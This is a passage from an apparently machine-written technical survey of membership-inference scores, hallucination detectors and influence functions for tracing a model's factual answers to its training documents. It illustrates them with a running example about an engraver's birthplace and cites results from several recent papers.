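| Linz | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.04 |

The average loss is 1.45. Zlib turns the sentence's 22 characters into 30 bytes, because its overhead outweighs any saving on such a short text. Dividing the loss by 30 gives a zlib ratio of 0.048. The reference model's loss is 1.63, so the difference is −0.18, all of which comes from "Linz". With $k$ at 40, Min-K% averages the two least probable tokens, "Reisz" and "Linz", and gives 3.11.

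The last token is enough to show how Min-K%++ scores each token. If the model gave Vienna 0.6, Graz 0.3 and Linz 0.1, the mean log-probability is −0.90 and the standard deviation 0.56, so "Linz" scores −2.5. If it gave one town 0.2 and eight others, including Linz, 0.1 each, "Linz" scores −0.5. "Linz" has the same probability in both cases, but only in the first are other towns much more probable.

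Deciding from any of these scores whether a text was in the training data requires a threshold, and setting one requires texts already known to be members or non-members.

### Membership scores and confidence measures

The loss is the negative of the average log-probability, which also serves as a confidence measure. When the text is the model's answer, with the question before it, the loss and the confidence are the same number with opposite signs, so a low loss on "Linz" can't corroborate the model's confidence in "Linz".

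The resemblance extends to other scores. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next Token Probabilities*, prove that one formula covers the loss, Min-K%, Min-K%++ and several simple hallucination detectors:

$$R = \sum_{i} g_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[\kappa_i \ge T].$$

Token $i$ contributes $g_i$ only if a second quantity, $\kappa_i$, reaches the threshold $T$. The loss counts every token, while Min-K% counts only the least probable ones. With a small enough $k$, Min-K% keeps only the least probable token, whose probability is also a common confidence measure. The zlib and reference-model ratios add outside information about how predictable the wording is, but not about whether the claim is true.

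Membership scores can also mistake model-written text for training data. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, tested GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages. The loss separated members from human-written non-members with an AUROC of 0.657. When GPT-Neo had written the non-members itself, the AUROC fell to 0.238, meaning that its own text looked more like training data than real training data did in about three quarters of comparisons. The AUROC for Min-K%++ fell to 0.024. When GPT-3.5 had written the non-members, the AUROC for the loss was 0.387. The zlib ratio was an exception, at 0.687 on GPT-Neo's text, and the reason is unclear. A hallucination is also text that a model produced because it was probable, so most of these scores would tend to mark it as training data.

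### How well the scores work on matched texts

A fair test requires members and non-members that differ only in membership. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMO-DETECT*, built such a test from nine kinds of text used to train OLMo 2. They took non-members from the same sources as the training data and discarded any that shared 20% or more of their 13-token phrases with it. They then chose members that matched the non-members in wording and, where possible, in date. For sources that OLMo's developers had filtered by quality, they chose members just above the cut-off and non-members just below it. As a check, they trained a classifier to tell members from non-members by their words alone, without using a language model. Its AUROC was within 0.02 of chance on every kind of text.

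The table gives the average AUROC for four of the 18 methods tested on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Mid-training is a late stage of training that uses selected text. Post-training includes the training on example conversations and the reinforcement learning that turn a base model into a chat model.

| Score | Pre-training text | Mid-training text | Post-training text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
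| Loss | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Zlib ratio | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Min-K% | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

The zlib ratio is one of the oldest and simplest methods, but no other method beat its average. The best method that learns from labelled examples matched that average, but dropped to 0.61 on kinds of text it had not trained on. The higher figures for later stages come mostly from collections of maths problems. The more effective methods averaged an AUROC of 0.88 on one set of school maths problems but only 0.61 on posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Most of a model's factual knowledge comes from pre-training text, where the zlib ratio is only slightly better than guessing.

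Shi and colleagues then replaced the matched members with randomly chosen ones. Every method's AUROC changed significantly on at least three of the seven kinds of text they tested this way, in one case by 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, AUROC rose by 0.29 for the loss and fell by 0.31 for the zlib ratio. A mismatched test set can therefore make a score look much better or much worse than it is.

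Many earlier successes came from test sets split by date. The widely used WikiMIA takes its members from Wikipedia before 2017 and its non-members from after 2023, so anything that recognises recent events can tell them apart. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) summarises the two studies that exposed the problem. Duan and colleagues (2024) compared training text with held-out text from the same corpus and found that scores on models of up to 12 billion parameters were barely better than chance. They attributed this to the size of the corpus, most of which a model sees about once, and to non-members that nearly duplicate members. Das and colleagues (2025) showed that classifiers can do very well on the date-split test sets without ever querying the model.

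### Stronger attacks

Better tools might find a signal that these scores miss. The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, trains many reference models on random subsets of the same data, so that each text is in some training sets and missing from others. It then checks whether the target model's loss on a text is more like the losses of the reference models that trained on it or of those that didn't. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to test LiRA at scale. With 128 reference models and a single pass through the data, the AUROC never reached 0.7, and for a billion-parameter model it was 0.553. The attack worked better when training data was repeated. One small model's AUROC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when they trained it twice on half of the data instead of once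 on all of it.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, used an even closer reference. They repeated the mid-training of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with the same data in the same order, but replaced 0.2% of the text chunks with new documents. They chose these documents by coin flip, one from each of 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty. The developer's original run showed what the model would have been like without the insertions, which makes this an unusually clean case of counterfactual retraining.

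For documents inserted once, the reference-model ratio had an AUROC of 0.767, but it caught only 3.8% of members at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members. Scores without a reference model stayed within 0.07 of chance. For scientific papers inserted several times, detection began to catch most members somewhere between four and eight insertions. The average score of 20 documents separated members from non-members with an AUROC of 0.99. A museum with a suitable reference model and comparable unpublished pages could therefore find out whether a model had trained on its catalogue of engravers, but not whether it had trained on the page about Reisz.

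In active reconstruction, Yin, Morris and colleagues train the model under test with reinforcement learning. They give it the beginning of each candidate text and reward continuations that resemble the real ending or one of several decoys. They expect the endings of members to become easier to reconstruct, because the model already holds traces of them. On scientific papers from OLMo 3's training data, the AUROC was 0.924, compared with 0.711 for the loss, but the non-members were newer papers. On maths problems that they split at random, it was 0.705, compared with 0.537 for the loss and 0.703 for a reference-model ratio. On properly matched text, the method's main advantage may therefore be that it doesn't need a reference model. It also did better on reworded problems, scoring 0.685 while the reference-model ratio fell to 0.601.

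### From a text to a fact

Even a membership test that was always right could show only that the biography was in the training data, not that the model had learned its facts. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, inserting a document once into the training data made each of its tokens about 2% more probable on average, and much of that gain can fade as training continues.

A fact can also have many sources. If fifty catalogues state in their own words that Reisz was born in Linz, a model may learn this even though no single catalogue leaves a detectable trace. Related texts can also make an unseen one look familiar. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted still gained 0.042 in log-probability per token, because the model had trained on other papers. Inserting a paper added only 0.023 beyond what its held-out partner gained. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language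 Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership a blurred target because a non-member may overlap heavily with the training data, while a paraphrased member no longer matches it.

A model may store a text without being able to use it. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily LiRA detected a text and how easily they could extract it from the model. Braun cites earlier work by Magar and Schwartz in which models memorised test questions without answering them any better.

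A memorised text may be false. If the genealogy site that places Reisz's birth in Graz was in the corpus, a membership test that correctly identified it as training data would support the wrong answer. There may also be no document to test, because someone with a question about Reisz has only the model's reply, and the loss on that reply is just another measure of the model's confidence.

### Where membership signals sit in a model

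The loss is read from the end of the model, so a stronger signal might exist further in. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, measured two quantities at each layer $\ell$:

$$D(\ell) = \overline{L_{\text{null}} - L_{\text{probe}}(\ell)}, \qquad U(\ell) = \overline{L_{\text{null}} - L_{\text{out}}(\ell)}.$$

The bar denotes an average over tokens. $L_{\text{null}}$ is the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. $L_{\text{probe}}$ is the loss of a linear probe trained to predict the next token from the layer's hidden state, and $L_{\text{out}}$ is the loss when the model's own output layer is applied directly to that state. $D$ therefore measures how much information about the text is present in the hidden state, and $U$ measures how much of that information the output layer can use.

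Fine-tuning on a set of texts increased both $U$ and $D$ more for those texts than for others. Active reconstruction instead lowered $U$ for all texts, but less for members, and its effect on $D$ differed little between members and non-members. It therefore seems to reveal membership by changing how the model uses stored information, not by adding to that information.

Evidence for a hidden signal in ordinary released models is weaker. A probe separated members from non-members with an AUROC of 0.78 on Wikipedia text split by date, well above that of a classifier that used only the text. On two sets of chat data without a date split, the best results were about 0.55 and 0.61. Braun built a probe test that corrects for surface differences between texts and found no reliable sign of membership, even in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions.

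Dai and colleagues also found a kind of training that does not show up in the loss. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. They trained Qwen2-7B this way on 640 problems and tracked 64 of them and 64 similar held-out problems. For comparison, they fine-tuned the model on written solutions.

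| Training | AUROC of the loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.491 |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 0.661 |
| Fine-tuning, two passes | 0.908 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.494 |

After reinforcement learning, the loss on the written solutions could not identify the training problems, but accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on those problems and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the others. The resulting gap of 8.2 points is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 15.9). These results fit the explanation that likelihood scores mainly detect training on a text's exact wording, since the reward never depended on how the solutions were worded.

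### Falsehoods that models learn from their own reasoning

Reinforcement learning does train a model on the wording of its own successful attempts. Suppose a model reasons that Reisz was born in Graz, then corrects itself and answers "Linz". The answer earns a reward, and training makes the whole passage more likely, including the sentence about Graz.

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models retain such sentences. They trained six open models on trivia questions and on questions about stories, and had GPT-4.1-mini pick out false statements from reasoning that led to correct answers. Each falsehood $h$ became one of four options in a multiple-choice question. If training produces successive versions $M_1, \ldots, M_T$ of the model, and $M_p$ is the version that first generated $h$, its memorisation score is

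$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T} a(M_j, h) - a(M_p, h),$$

where $a$ is 1 if the model chooses the falsehood and 0 if it does not. The score is thus the average rise in how often later versions choose it. (To save computation, they estimated it from eight saved versions.)

Models chose the reinforced falsehoods 4.83 percentage points more often after training on them. For falsehoods that the models produced on questions outside the training set, the increase was 0.17 points. This comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of rewarding a falsehood from the effect of training on its question. However, the log-probability of the reinforced falsehoods rose sharply at the update that followed their appearance and stayed up, which supports reward as the explanation.

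Retracting a falsehood made almost no difference to scores on the trivia questions, at most 0.18 points in any model. When the correct answer was "None of the above", the models chose it 7.23 points less often after the falsehood had appeared in training. Choosing a falsehood from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, so these figures don't measure how often models hallucinate in normal use.

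The effect was strongest on hard questions, probably because of how the training method weights attempts. It subtracts the average reward for a question from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation to get the attempt's weight. A successful attempt gets a weight of 2.6 if it is the only success in eight, but 0.6 if six of the eight succeed. Training therefore reinforces any false statements in a rare success much more strongly.

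Both kinds of data-side check described so far fail on these hallucinations. A search of the pre-training corpus might find no trace of the claim about Graz, because the model wrote it during later training. A membership score might correctly indicate that the model had trained on the sentence, but that is no reason to believe the claim. The log-probability is also misleading, because training has raised it for a false claim.

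### Detectors for both hallucination and exposure

Two papers from 2026 treat hallucination and training exposure as related detection problems. Bar-Shalom and colleagues built LOS-Net, a small network with about a million parameters. For each token, it takes in the 1,000 highest probabilities in the model's prediction, together with the probability and rank of the token that actually appeared. They trained it separately for the two tasks. These are its AUROCs for detecting wrong answers on two factual question sets, next to those of other measures:

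| Measure | HotpotQA, Mistral 7B | Movies, Mistral 7B | HotpotQA, Llama 3 8B | Movies, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.630 | 0.610 | 0.610 | 0.730 |
| P(True) | 0.540 | 0.620 | 0.550 | 0.660 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.677 | 0.702 | 0.656 | 0.723 |
| LOS-Net | 0.729 | 0.722 | 0.726 | 0.774 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.730 | 0.720 | 0.770 | 0.780 |

LOS-Net beat semantic entropy in all four cases without generating extra answers, but it required training on answers marked right or wrong. A version that used only each actual token's probability and rank scored 0.697 on HotpotQA with Mistral, so the full predictions seem to carry additional information. Without retraining, LOS-Net did not beat the simpler probability scores on a new question set.

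On the exposure task, LOS-Net identified excerpts from books in the training data of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model with an AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.762 for the loss. The non-members were books published after 2023, so this result has the same weakness as the older test sets. LOS-Net also never uses its exposure predictions to assess an answer. Its success on both tasks shows that the same type of input can be used for both, but it doesn't establish that exposure predicts hallucination.

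In *Analysis of Memorization Signals in Open-Weight Language Models*, a paper for the EvalLLM 2026 workshop, Semmar and SanJuan looked inside the model for signs of memorisation. Their score combines the size of the feed-forward block's update in the last layer with how closely that update aligns with the attention block's. Earlier research associates the feed-forward block with stored knowledge. They tested the score on 50 questions about COVID-19. For Llama 3.1 8B, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.673, compared with 0.656 for an energy score computed from the model's raw outputs, 0.640 for P(True) and 0.595 for entropy. It also came first on two smaller models, at 0.595 and 0.579. With only 50 questions, chance can easily move an AUROC by 0.08, much more than the 0.017 lead over the energy score on Llama.

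Semmar and SanJuan suggest that a confident correct answer may be a sign of memorisation. They had no record of which papers the models had trained on, so they could test how well the score predicts correctness but not how it relates to exposure. A direct test could use coin flips, as Banaei and colleagues did, to decide which of a set of matched documents stating obscure facts to add to the training data. Researchers could then check whether the documents' membership scores help predict which questions the model answers correctly, beyond what its confidence already predicts.

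## How influence functions trace an answer to training documents

Influence functions estimate how training on a document, such as Anton Reisz's biography, affected a model's answers. A membership score may suggest only that the model trained on the document. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to neural networks.

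### The influence formula

The derivation starts from a model whose weights $\theta^*$ minimise the average loss over $N$ training documents,

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta).$$

The gradient of a document's loss, $\nabla L$, lists how fast that loss changes as each weight increases. At a minimum of $J$, the gradient of $J$ is zero, because otherwise a small change to the weights would lower $J$.

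Now suppose that training gives one document, $z$, a small extra weight $\epsilon$, and so minimises $J(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$.

1. At the new minimum the two gradients cancel: $\nabla J + \epsilon \nabla L(z) = 0$.
2. Moving the weights by a small amount $\Delta\theta$ changes $\nabla J$ from zero to about $H\Delta\theta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which says how sharply the loss curves in each direction.
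3. Combining these gives $\Delta\theta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$.
4. Removing the document means setting $\epsilon = -1/N$, so the weights move by about $\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$.
5. To find the effect on an answer $q$, multiply this movement by the gradient of the answer's loss:

$$\text{rise in } L(q) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

The product without the $1/N$ is the influence score. A positive score means that removing the document would make the answer less probable, so the document supports it. The genealogy site that places Reisz's birth in Graz would probably have a positive score for "Graz" and a negative one for "Linz". (Koh and Liang's formula has the opposite sign, because it gives the effect of adding weight to a document.)

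The Hessian matters because changing some weights raises the training loss more than changing others. Take a model with two weights and an answer whose gradient is (1, 1). Document A has the gradient (1, 0) and document B has (0, 1), so the dot product of either with the answer's gradient is 1. If the loss has a curvature of 10 along the first weight and 0.5 along the second, dividing by the curvature gives influence scores of 0.1 for A and 2 for B. A's score is lower because changing the first weight would worsen many other predictions, while few depend on the second. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points.

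### A fact stated once and a fact stated ten times

A toy model shows how influence depends on repetition. Suppose a model stores each fact in a single number $w$, where 1 means fully learned and 0 means not learned at all. The corpus states the fact $n$ times. Each copy pulls $w$ towards 1, and a penalty on large weights, which statisticians call a ridge penalty, pulls it towards 0. Training minimises

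$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,n\,(w-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2,$$

which gives $w = n/(n+1)$. The effect of deleting one copy is easy to calculate exactly and to compare with the influence formula. The Hessian here is $n+1$ and each copy's gradient is $-1/(n+1)$. Because the loss is a sum and not an average, the $1/N$ drops out, and the formula predicts a fall of $1/(n+1)^2$.

| Copies | Value learned | Fall after deleting one copy | Fall the formula predicts |
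|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.0091 | 0.0083 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.000099 | 0.000098 |

Deleting the only copy of a fact from the training data erases the fact, while deleting one of ten copies changes the value by less than 0.01. So when many documents support a fact, no single one has much influence. An unsupported answer may not have an influential document either, so uniformly small scores can mean that many documents support the answer or that none do.

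The formula is accurate when each document matters little, but it underestimates the effect of a sole source by half because it approximates a curve with a straight line. Adding up individual scores can underestimate the combined effect of a group of documents by much more. With ten copies, the predicted falls add up to 0.083, but deleting all ten lowers the value by 0.909.

Large models show a similar spread. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) examined language models with up to 52 billion parameters. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. In a scan of 5 million passages for eight answers, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. The answers contained far more information than a score of 1 represents, so Grosse and colleagues concluded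 that the model had learned them from many passages together. Still, in a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the answer. The scan covered only part of the corpus, so it could have missed a stronger source.

### What the calculation costs

For $n$ training examples and $p$ weights, computing and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations. A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries, which at four bytes each would fill about 4 million terabytes.

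However, the calculation requires only the product of the inverse and the answer's gradient, not the whole inverse. Koh and Liang approximated this product with an iterative method that never builds the matrix. Each step takes about as much computation as a gradient, and an accurate result often takes thousands of steps. The whole process must be repeated for each new answer. With the product in hand, scoring a document requires only the document's gradient and one multiplication.

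Most of the computation then goes into those document gradients. Computing a document's gradient takes the same work as training on it, so scoring an entire corpus takes about as much computation as pre-training the model. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this work. One was to score only the 10,000 passages that best matched the query under a version of BM25, a search formula that ranks documents by shared words and gives rare words more weight. This takes little computation, but it excludes passages related to the query in meaning but not in wording. The other was to scan at least 10 million unfiltered passages for many answers at once. By compressing the answers' gradients, they could keep hundreds in memory and compute each passage's gradient only once.

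### Approximating the Hessian

Most methods replace the Hessian with a matrix that needs only first derivatives. They compute the gradient of the log-probability for many tokens, take the outer product of each gradient with itself, and average the results. If the tokens are sampled from the model's own predictions, this average equals the Gauss–Newton Hessian, $G$, which assumes that the network's outputs change linearly with its weights. $G$ has as many entries as the true Hessian, so each method also has to compress it.

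| Method | What it uses in place of the Hessian |
|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Nothing; it multiplies the two gradients as though the loss curved equally in every direction |
| TRAK | One matrix, built from candidate documents' gradients after a random projection to far fewer numbers |
| LoGra | A small matrix for each layer, built from compressed gradients |
| TrackStar | A small matrix for each layer, built from compressed gradients, after which it scales every gradient to the same length |
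| EK-FAC | A matrix for each layer, assembled from two much smaller ones, with no compression of the gradients |

EK-FAC uses the fact that a layer's gradient at each token is the product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. Consider a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, which has a million weights. Its full block of the Hessian would have $10^{12}$ entries. If the inputs and the output gradients vary independently, two matrices of a million entries each are enough to reconstruct the block. They are only approximately independent, so EK-FAC also measures the curvature along each of the million directions that these matrices define. The total is 3 million numbers, and inverting the two small matrices takes about $2 \times 10^9$ operations, compared with $10^{18}$ for the full block. The method ignores interactions between layers, and Grosse and colleagues applied it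 only to the feed-forward layers, leaving out the attention layers.

LoGra and TrackStar instead save computation by compressing the gradients. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), LoGra reduced gradients for 129.9 million trainable weights to 126,976 numbers, about a thousandth as many. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024), which introduced LoGra, reports accuracy competitive with methods that need more computation. Compressed gradients are also small enough to store, so a researcher can compute them once and reuse them for later questions. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), TrackStar did this for an 8-billion-parameter model and a corpus of 365 million passages. TrackStar scored every candidate without first filtering by shared words, and the computation this requires grows in proportion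 to the size of the model and the corpus.

Ignoring curvature altogether, as gradient similarity does, makes the rankings worse. On an 810-million-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC's top-ranked passages clearly shared words with the query, whereas gradient similarity's had no noticeable relation to it.

### Methods that avoid inverting the Hessian

Unrolled differentiation instead follows a document's effect through training. It calculates how a small change in the document's weight alters the model at each training step, including how later steps preserve or erase the change. It tends to be more accurate than an influence function but takes much more computation.

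SOURCE approximates the process by dividing training into segments. Suppose a segment has $\Delta$ steps with an average learning rate of $\eta$. For a direction with curvature $\mu$, an influence function multiplies the gradient by $1/\mu$, while SOURCE multiplies it by

$$\frac{1-(1-\eta\mu)^{\Delta}}{\mu}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the influence function's factor and SOURCE's are both about 0.1 where the curvature is 10. Where the curvature is 0.01, the influence function's factor is 100 and SOURCE's is about 1, because 1,000 small steps could not have moved the weights far. SOURCE still needs estimates of curvature, but nearly flat directions no longer produce enormous scores. *Under the Influence* leaves out SOURCE and a related method, MAGIC, because they scale poorly to large numbers of questions.

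*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes DABGO, a method that reverses the calculation. It trains two copies of the trained model for ten small steps each, one to make the answer more probable and the other to make it less probable. It then ranks the training documents by how much their loss differs between the two copies. This works, at least for small steps, because swapping $q$ and $z$ in the influence formula leaves the product unchanged.

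Scoring a document this way only requires running the two copies on it, without computing its gradient. DABGO avoids the full Hessian, but its training steps use a simplified curvature estimate with one number per weight. The ranking ignores the sign of the difference, so it doesn't distinguish documents that support an answer from those that count against it. Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on small GPT-2-style models and two corpora, the larger of which had 230 million tokens.

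*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses the Bayesian influence function, which replaces the Hessian with sampling. The method samples many settings of the weights near the trained ones and measures the loss on the document and the loss on the answer at each setting. The document supports the answer if the two losses rise and fall together.

### Tokens the model already predicts well

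A document's gradient is a sum over its tokens, and a token contributes less the better the model predicts it. For a token with probability $p$, the usual training loss, called cross-entropy, is $-\log p$. An alternative is the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If $p'$ is the rate at which $p$ changes with some weight, the derivatives of the two losses are $-p'/p$ and $-p'/\big(p(1-p)\big)$. It follows that

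$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

Yu and colleagues prove that the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the model's raw output scores always has a length between 1 and 1.42. The strength of a token's contribution at those scores therefore depends almost entirely on the factor $1-p$. This factor is 0.5 for a token predicted with probability 0.5 and 0.01 for one predicted with probability 0.99, so the second token counts about 50 times less.

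This makes facts harder to trace. A model that has learned Reisz's birthplace may give "Linz" a probability of 0.99 when it processes his biography again. The name of an obscure printer in the next sentence might get a probability of 0.01, and would count 99 times as much. The document's gradient would then mostly reflect text unrelated to the birthplace. Koh and Liang found the same factor in a simple classifier and noted that outliers can dominate a model's parameters.

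The derivation of the factor is correct. In the toy model, each copy's gradient also shrinks as the fact becomes better supported, and deleting one copy does have less effect. But someone tracing a fact usually wants to find the documents that taught it, perhaps early in training when "Linz" was still improbable, and those documents get little credit when influence is computed from the final weights. Methods such as SOURCE, which use versions of the model saved earlier in training, could recover some of that credit.

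Some methods already partly change this weighting. TRAK computes log-odds gradients but then multiplies each document's score by 1 minus the average probability of its tokens, to return to the usual loss. TrackStar scales each document's gradient to the same length, which removes differences in length between documents, but within a document the printer's name still outweighs "Linz". Yu and colleagues used log-odds gradients for every token, which made several methods better at finding the documents that stated a fact. Strictly speaking, the resulting score no longer estimates the effect of removing a document under the loss the developers used.

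### What the score estimates in a neural network

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier to save money or avoid overfitting. It also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, but a neural network's loss is flat in many directions, where the inverse Hessian doesn't exist, and curves downwards in some, where it has the wrong sign. The derivation also assumes that training on the same data always produces the same model. The result depends on the random starting weights and the order of the data, and Nadkarni and colleagues' repeated runs differed even when both were fixed.

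*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice. The standard fix replaces $H^{-1}$ with $(G + \lambda I)^{-1}$, where $G$ is the Gauss–Newton Hessian. $G$ never has negative curvature, and the damping term $\lambda$ adds a little curvature in every direction. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the inverse multiplies a flat direction by 10 instead of by infinity.

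In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022), the central argument is that this repair changes what the score estimates. The new target is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. For a model with trained weights $\theta^s$, it is the setting of the weights that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta,\theta^s) \;-\; \epsilon L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

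The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data, the middle term rewards a higher loss on document $z$, and the last term penalises changes in the model's weights. The PBRF therefore describes how the finished model would change if it had to unlearn the document while disturbing everything else as little as possible, rather than a model that never saw the document. *Steering by Influence* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the repaired formula is the exact influence on this other quantity, rather than an approximation to the original influence.

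Bae and colleagues compared influence scores with the PBRF and with actual retraining, deleting one random example at a time from the training data of networks that classify handwritten digits. These are the correlations between the predicted and measured changes in test loss:

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
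| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 deleted examples per network, chance alone could easily produce correlations of up to about 0.44 in either direction. The retraining columns show no consistent relation, but the last column shows a strong one. In a small language model, the largest source of disagreement with retraining was that training had stopped before reaching a minimum.

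Grosse and colleagues therefore checked EK-FAC against the PBRF rather than against retraining. They do not establish how well the PBRF reflects learning, and they expect it to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of new circuits. This omission is serious for factual recall, because Zucchet and colleagues found that models form their recall circuits before they learn individual facts.

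*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) explains the failed comparisons differently. Because training is random, the paper treats each finished model as one draw from a distribution of possible models. Removing a document usually shifts this distribution very little, so a single retrained model mostly reflects random variation between runs. In the toy model, deleting one of ten copies lowers the learned value by 0.0091. If random differences between runs had a standard deviation of 0.05, detecting that fall with reasonable confidence would take about 240 models trained with the copy and 240 without it.

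They also prove that influence functions don't require a single best solution. If training runs long enough with shrinking steps and settles into any local minimum, unrolled differentiation converges, under some further conditions, to the influence formula plus a component along flat directions. In a small regression task, the two methods' predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. On this account, the score estimates how to shift a model drawn from the original distribution so that it resembles one trained without the document.

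The two accounts differ on what more retraining would show. If noise is the main problem, averaging over enough retrained models should make the results match the scores. If Bae and colleagues are right, some disagreement would remain, because damping and early stopping change what the formula estimates. Developers rarely train large language models until the loss reaches a minimum, so the PBRF is the safer interpretation for these models.

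A document's influence can also change during training. Lee and colleagues trained a small network to learn the features of animals and plants. Examples of dogs helped the network learn about sparrows while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but hindered it later, when it was learning to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog examples confirmed the reversal. A score computed from the finished weights can therefore have the wrong sign for a document's effect earlier in training.

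These scores are also hard to apply to chatbots, because most of the research concerns pre-trained models. Grosse and colleagues took many of their test answers from an AI assistant but computed influence on smaller, pre-trained models. Their results suggest how a model became able to produce an answer, but not why later training led the assistant to give it.

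## Whether influence scores find the documents a fact came from

Influence scores can show that a model hallucinated because it never learned a fact from its training data only if they can also find the source of a fact it did learn. When a model correctly answers that Anton Reisz was born in Linz, the biography that gives his birthplace should rank near the top of the training documents by influence. This task is called fact tracing, and a plain word search has been hard to beat at it.

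Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) proposed the task and built the first test of it in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. To be sure where each fact came from, they chose facts that a trained model could not state, turned sentences containing those facts into fill-in-the-blank exercises, and fine-tuned the model on them. A good tracing method should then pick out the exercises that contain a given fact. They tested TracIn, which multiplies the gradient of the question by the gradient of a training example at several checkpoints and adds up the products. They also tested methods that compare the model's hidden states. BM25, which only looks for shared words and does not use the model, was more precise than both.

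The test favoured BM25 because the questions shared words with their sources. The model may also have almost known some of the facts already, which would leave it little to learn from the exercises, a problem Akyürek and colleagues called saturation. They made a second test with 5,000 invented entities, each written in four ways (such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV"), and there the gradient methods were much more competitive. *FASTTRACK* (2024) reports that BM25's precision and recall also fell sharply on real facts once the researchers paraphrased the questions. TracIn tended to retrieve sentences with the same word blanked out, probably because predicting the same word produces similar gradients. It could therefore retrieve a sentence about a bridge in Linz as a source for Reisz's birthplace.

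### Searching the whole corpus

To save computation, Akyürek and colleagues gave each method a short list of candidates that always included the true sources. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* shows how much this raises scores. It uses the mean reciprocal rank, an average over questions in which a question counts as 1 if a true source comes first, 1/2 if the best-placed source comes second, and so on. TRAK scored 0.401 when it searched for the source among 300 wrong sentences, and 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million. The researchers attribute this mainly to TRAK correcting its gradients for each whole example instead of each token, and not scaling them to the same length. TrackStar did better than the other gradient methods, but BM25 found more of the passages that state the fact.

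The order of TrackStar and BM25 reversed on a test of influence. The researchers trained the finished 8-billion-parameter model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured how much more probable the correct answer became. TrackStar's passages raised the probability more than BM25's did. Many of TrackStar's passages stated the fact, while others only reinforced a common answer, a type of relation or a name. The test suits gradient methods, though, because the product of two gradients estimates the effect of one training step. It also measures what a finished model would gain from training on the passage again, which may differ from what it learned the first time. The influential passages stated the fact more often in larger models and after more training.

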